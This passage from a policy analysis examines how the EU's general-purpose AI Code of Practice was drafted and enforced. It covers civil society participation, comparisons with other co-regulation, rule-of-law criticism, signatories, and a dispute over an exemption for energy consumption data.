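In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google made the opposite complaint, that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". The thirty-odd invited providers were indeed a small part of a Plenary of about a thousand. But the Plenary never voted, so numbers mattered less than the chance to explain a point to a Chair, and the providers had more of those chances.

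Google was inconsistent about who led the working groups. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, said that "members of civil society" led them. Google's paper for members of parliament on the same day correctly called the leaders academic experts.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain took a more forgiving view. He told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", in which the AI Office included civil society, although the Act did not oblige it to, and gave providers direct access in return. This is a fair description of how the design came about, given that the Commission seems to have considered starting with providers alone. Many civil society groups would presumably have accepted the compromise over being excluded. But it did not require the AI Office to withhold the minutes or the participant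 list, or to hold the civil society workshop last. The Office could have corrected all three with little disadvantage to the companies.

### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process on 2 April 2025, three days after comments on the third draft closed. It had warned that AI-generated deepfakes and propaganda threaten the right to reliable information, but the third draft did not require providers to assess these threats as a separate risk.

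Other organisations shared its objections but stayed. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups had already protested to Virkkunen that the third draft made protections against discrimination and child sexual abuse material voluntary, though they acknowledged the Chairs' efforts. Participants who remained wrote again in April, in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). One representative anonymously told the investigators that staying allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the result, but "the bare minimums" might drop further if groups like theirs left.

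A provider that walked out would take a signature with it, whereas the Commission could finish the Code without Reporters Without Borders, and did.

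## Whether the process is a model for co-regulation

About four weeks after the Code came out, Chatham House argued that its architects had given future decision-makers "a playbook for democratically making decisions about AI", though it acknowledged that the process offered cautionary tales as well as good practice. The process is a form of co-regulation, in which a law sets duties and private parties help write the detailed rules under public supervision. The EU has tried other forms of co-regulation, and comparing the process with those is fairer than comparing it with an ideal procedure that nobody has ever run.

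### Three other ways to write the rules

| | Who writes | Who may comment | Procedural rules | Time taken | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Thirteen experts appointed by the AI Office | Registered participants | Article 56 and the AI Office's own call | Just over 11 months from call to publication | A recognised way to show compliance |
| Disinformation code (2018) | Online platforms and advertising bodies | A "sounding board" of media, academics and civil society | None in law | About 4 months | None |
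| Harmonised standards | Committees of experts, mostly sent by national standards bodies | Anyone, through a national standards body | Regulation 1025/2012 and the standards bodies' rules | Often 3 years or more | Presumption of conformity |
| Code on AI-generated content (2026) | Experts appointed by the AI Office | Registered participants | The AI Act and the AI Office's own call | About 9 months from call to publication | A recognised way to show compliance |

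The 2018 disinformation code shows how weak rules can be when companies write them for themselves. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among its first signatories. The sounding board complained that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement, and the Commission's review found serious shortcomings two years later. A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with fact-checkers and civil society groups among its 34 signatories. The MEPs who objected in 2024 to drafting the AI code with only AI providers therefore had a good precedent for their concern.

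The AI Office avoided that mistake by appointing independent authors. But the Chairs dropped their planned performance indicators, even though a lack of indicators was one of the main complaints about the 2018 text. Better drafting did not keep the platforms committed to the disinformation code either. Twitter left it in May 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

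Harmonised standards follow much firmer procedures. National standards bodies put a draft out for public comment and later vote on it. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards bodies to help small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social organisations take part. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short of the law, it can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then withdraw its recognition of all or part of the standard.

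The Code's delay looks modest next to the delay in standards for high-risk AI systems. The Commission asked for those standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Firm procedures have not made standard-setting especially open or balanced either. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry involvement could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work on AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A small organisation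 that found the Code's working groups hard to follow would probably find it harder to follow technical committees over several years.

### What the AI Office did the second time

The code on AI-generated content is the closest comparison, because the AI Office designed it after hearing the complaints about the first code. It covers marking AI-generated material and labelling deepfakes. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) invited companies, civil society organisations and academics to apply to join working groups led by Chairs and Vice-Chairs whom the AI Office would appoint. The Chairs would again write the first draft, drawing on a public consultation.

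The AI Office changed less than its critics might have hoped. It cut the working groups from four to two and opened the process to new kinds of participant, such as firms that make marking techniques and associations of "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. In its announcement, it promised an "inclusive, transparent and iterative" approach and did not mention separate workshops for providers. It may have dropped those workshops, but the announcement is short and it may have arranged them later.

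The timetable clearly improved. The AI Office planned about ten months of drafting from October 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies had 53 days before the duties began, compared with 23 for the general-purpose Code. The narrower subject made the drafters' job easier, but independent experts and open participation did not make the earlier rush unavoidable.

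About 190 organisations had signed the transparency code by the end of July, according to *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* from CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. Far fewer have signed the general-purpose Code, but the transparency code is open to deployers as well as providers, and there are vastly more deployers.

That the AI Office used nearly the same design again shows that officials found it workable. It is weaker evidence that the participants did.

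### The rule-of-law objection

In April 2025, after the third draft came out, the legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the whole arrangement in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law" even though private bodies write them. Ebers expected it to treat the Code the same way, because the Code would also have legal and practical consequences. The Code would then have to satisfy the rule of law in both its drafting and its content. But while Regulation 1025/2012 governs standards, the Code's drafters had only Article 56, which Ebers considered vague. He described a process with "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards".

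Ebers also thought that the draft added duties that legislators had never agreed to. He gave three main examples:

- Providers of the most capable models would have to get outside evaluators to assess systemic risks before release.
- Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third-party datasets came from crawlers that respected websites' opt-outs.
- Providers would have to take steps against copyright infringement by systems built on their models, and prohibit such uses in their terms.

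Part of Ebers's legal argument no longer holds. He assumed that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it through an implementing act (a binding measure that applies a law in detail), and that it would then create a presumption of conformity. Providers were able to sign without any such act, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act expressly provides that codes create no such presumption. He also overstated his case in writing that Parliament had no input and member states had no oversight, since the Chairs briefed MEPs and met the AI Board's subgroup.

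His procedural point is stronger. The AI Office wrote the call for participants itself, so it could depart from the call without breaking any law. Participants who said they had never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops could complain, but they had no rule to enforce.

He was partly vindicated on the content. The drafters dropped the dataset measure, which authors' organisations had wanted to strengthen. They kept the external evaluators and a ban on infringing uses, as the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola describes in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code can include measures that the law does not require, because a company that dislikes them can decline to sign. It would be a problem if the AI Office treated those measures as requirements of the Act.

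### How strong the safeguards are

The main check on the finished text was the adequacy assessment, in which the Commission and the AI Board judged whether the Code covered the Act's duties. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That was 22 days after the Code came out and one day before the duties began to apply.

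By then it would have been very awkward for the Commission to say no. On 17 July the AI Office had invited companies to sign and promised to list them publicly on 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). A negative opinion would have meant that the first signatories had signed an inadequate document, and there was nothing to replace it. The Commission was also judging a process its own AI Office had organised. The AI Board assessed the Code separately, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Its endorsement carries somewhat more weight because the member states, which make up the Board, did not run the drafting.

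The second possible safeguard was approval by implementing act, but legislators abolished that option in July 2026. The change addresses Ebers's fear that a code could become law without going through the normal legislative process. It also removes the only step that would have required a committee of member states to vote formally and produced a binding act that a court could review.

This leaves little for the courts to review. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation because it was not binding, and it would probably refuse to review a voluntary code, or an opinion endorsing one, for the same reason. A provider that the Commission fines can challenge the fine, and the judges would then interpret the Act for themselves. But a writers' association that considers the Code too lenient has no fine to challenge, so it would need to raise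 the matter in a national court and persuade that court to refer a question to the Court of Justice. The companies therefore have better access to the courts as well, although this is a result of general EU law, not of anything the AI Office did.

### Who signed, and what signatures are worth

Some 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Any provider can still sign by sending the AI Office a form.

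Chatham House took the signatures as a sign that technology companies may complain about Brussels' rules but will mostly try to comply. This is reasonable, since most of the leading Western developers signed a text that several of them had criticised. But signing was also the easy option, because the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on whether they kept to the Code. It also indicated that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith, a concession that Gasiola called an informal grace period. The AI Office gave up little by this, because it had no power to fine anyone during that year.

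The Commission needed providers' signatures more than it needed any particular measure in the code. If every large provider had refused to sign, the AI Office would have had to assess each company's separate case for how it complied. Meta's refusal made the threat of not signing credible. Nobody has shown which concessions, if any, the drafters made to avoid refusals, but they had strong reason to consider the risk.

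This leverage has limits. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing was much less risky in 2025, so providers were in their strongest position while the text was still open and enforcement was a year away. This is a weakness in the process as a model. A regulator that wants to bargain less should have its enforcement powers in place before it asks for signatures.

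According to the European Commission, signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the application of the Code consistent. This makes sense because companies need to know what a measure means in practice. But it also lets providers keep their separate channel after the drafting, when the other participants no longer have working groups to attend.

### Enforcement since August 2026

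The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects companies to have prepared their documentation and to have either signed the Code or complied with "its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream providers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

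If Mätzler's wording reflects the AI Office's view, the Code now matters even to companies that rejected it. The Act lets a non-signatory show by other means that it complies with the Act itself, not with the Code's chapters. A provider that skipped outside evaluation, for instance, might have to explain why, although Ebers could find no such duty in the law. Gasiola predicted in 2025 that the Code could become a benchmark even if not every provider adopted it.

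Mätzler's law firm represents AI providers before the authorities, so he has seen requests that outsiders have not, but he also has a commercial reason to make compliance sound demanding. The AI Office may simply be using the Code's three chapters as a convenient list of topics. Its first contested decision should show whether that is so, but none appears to have been published yet.

### The complaint about energy data

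A dispute over one item in the Code shows how hard it is to correct. The Act requires providers to document their models' energy consumption. If the figure is unknown, they can base it on the computing resources used, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. But the Code's form for this information contains an exemption for missing energy data.

Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the exemption a loophole. On 29 July 2025 he urged the Commission to address it in the adequacy assessment, according to *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Three days later the Commission found the Code adequate. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in October Lagodinsky complained to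 the Ombudsman that the exemption violated the Act's binding text and made the duty unenforceable.

The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, listed as case 3162/2025/MIK in Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to answer the point about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual elements of the Code and how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act.

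The Commission's position is defensible, because if officials could rewrite a measure after publication, the authors' independence would mean little and companies would be signed up to something they had not read. But the Commission could have acted without rewriting anything, by asking the Chairs to fix the form before it gave its opinion or by saying in the opinion that the exemption could not override the Act. If xAI could accept one chapter out of three, it is hard to see why the Commission could not at least comment on one line of a form. Had the Code been a harmonised standard, the Commission could have withheld recognition from the defective part.

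The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026, more than fourteen months after Lagodinsky first raised the problem. The Ombudswoman "encouraged" the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot give institutions orders, and an encouragement is mild even by the office's standards. By then, legislators had abolished the power to adopt the implementing act, which made the question about it pointless.

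The AI Office can still ask a provider for energy figures under the Act, whatever the form allows. If it asked a signatory, it would have to look beyond the Code, despite having promised signatories that it would focus on the Code.

The other remedy is to revise the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review it at least every two years, with the first review no later than the summer of 2027. The Office may issue guidance on unclear concepts before then. The Commission has not announced that it will use the review to close the energy gap. Signatories will receive any new text "for their consideration" and be invited to sign again, and they can withdraw their signatures at any time. A company that prefers the present exemption could therefore refuse the corrected version. The FAQ does not mention sending new text to the thousand or so participants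 who commented on the original drafts.
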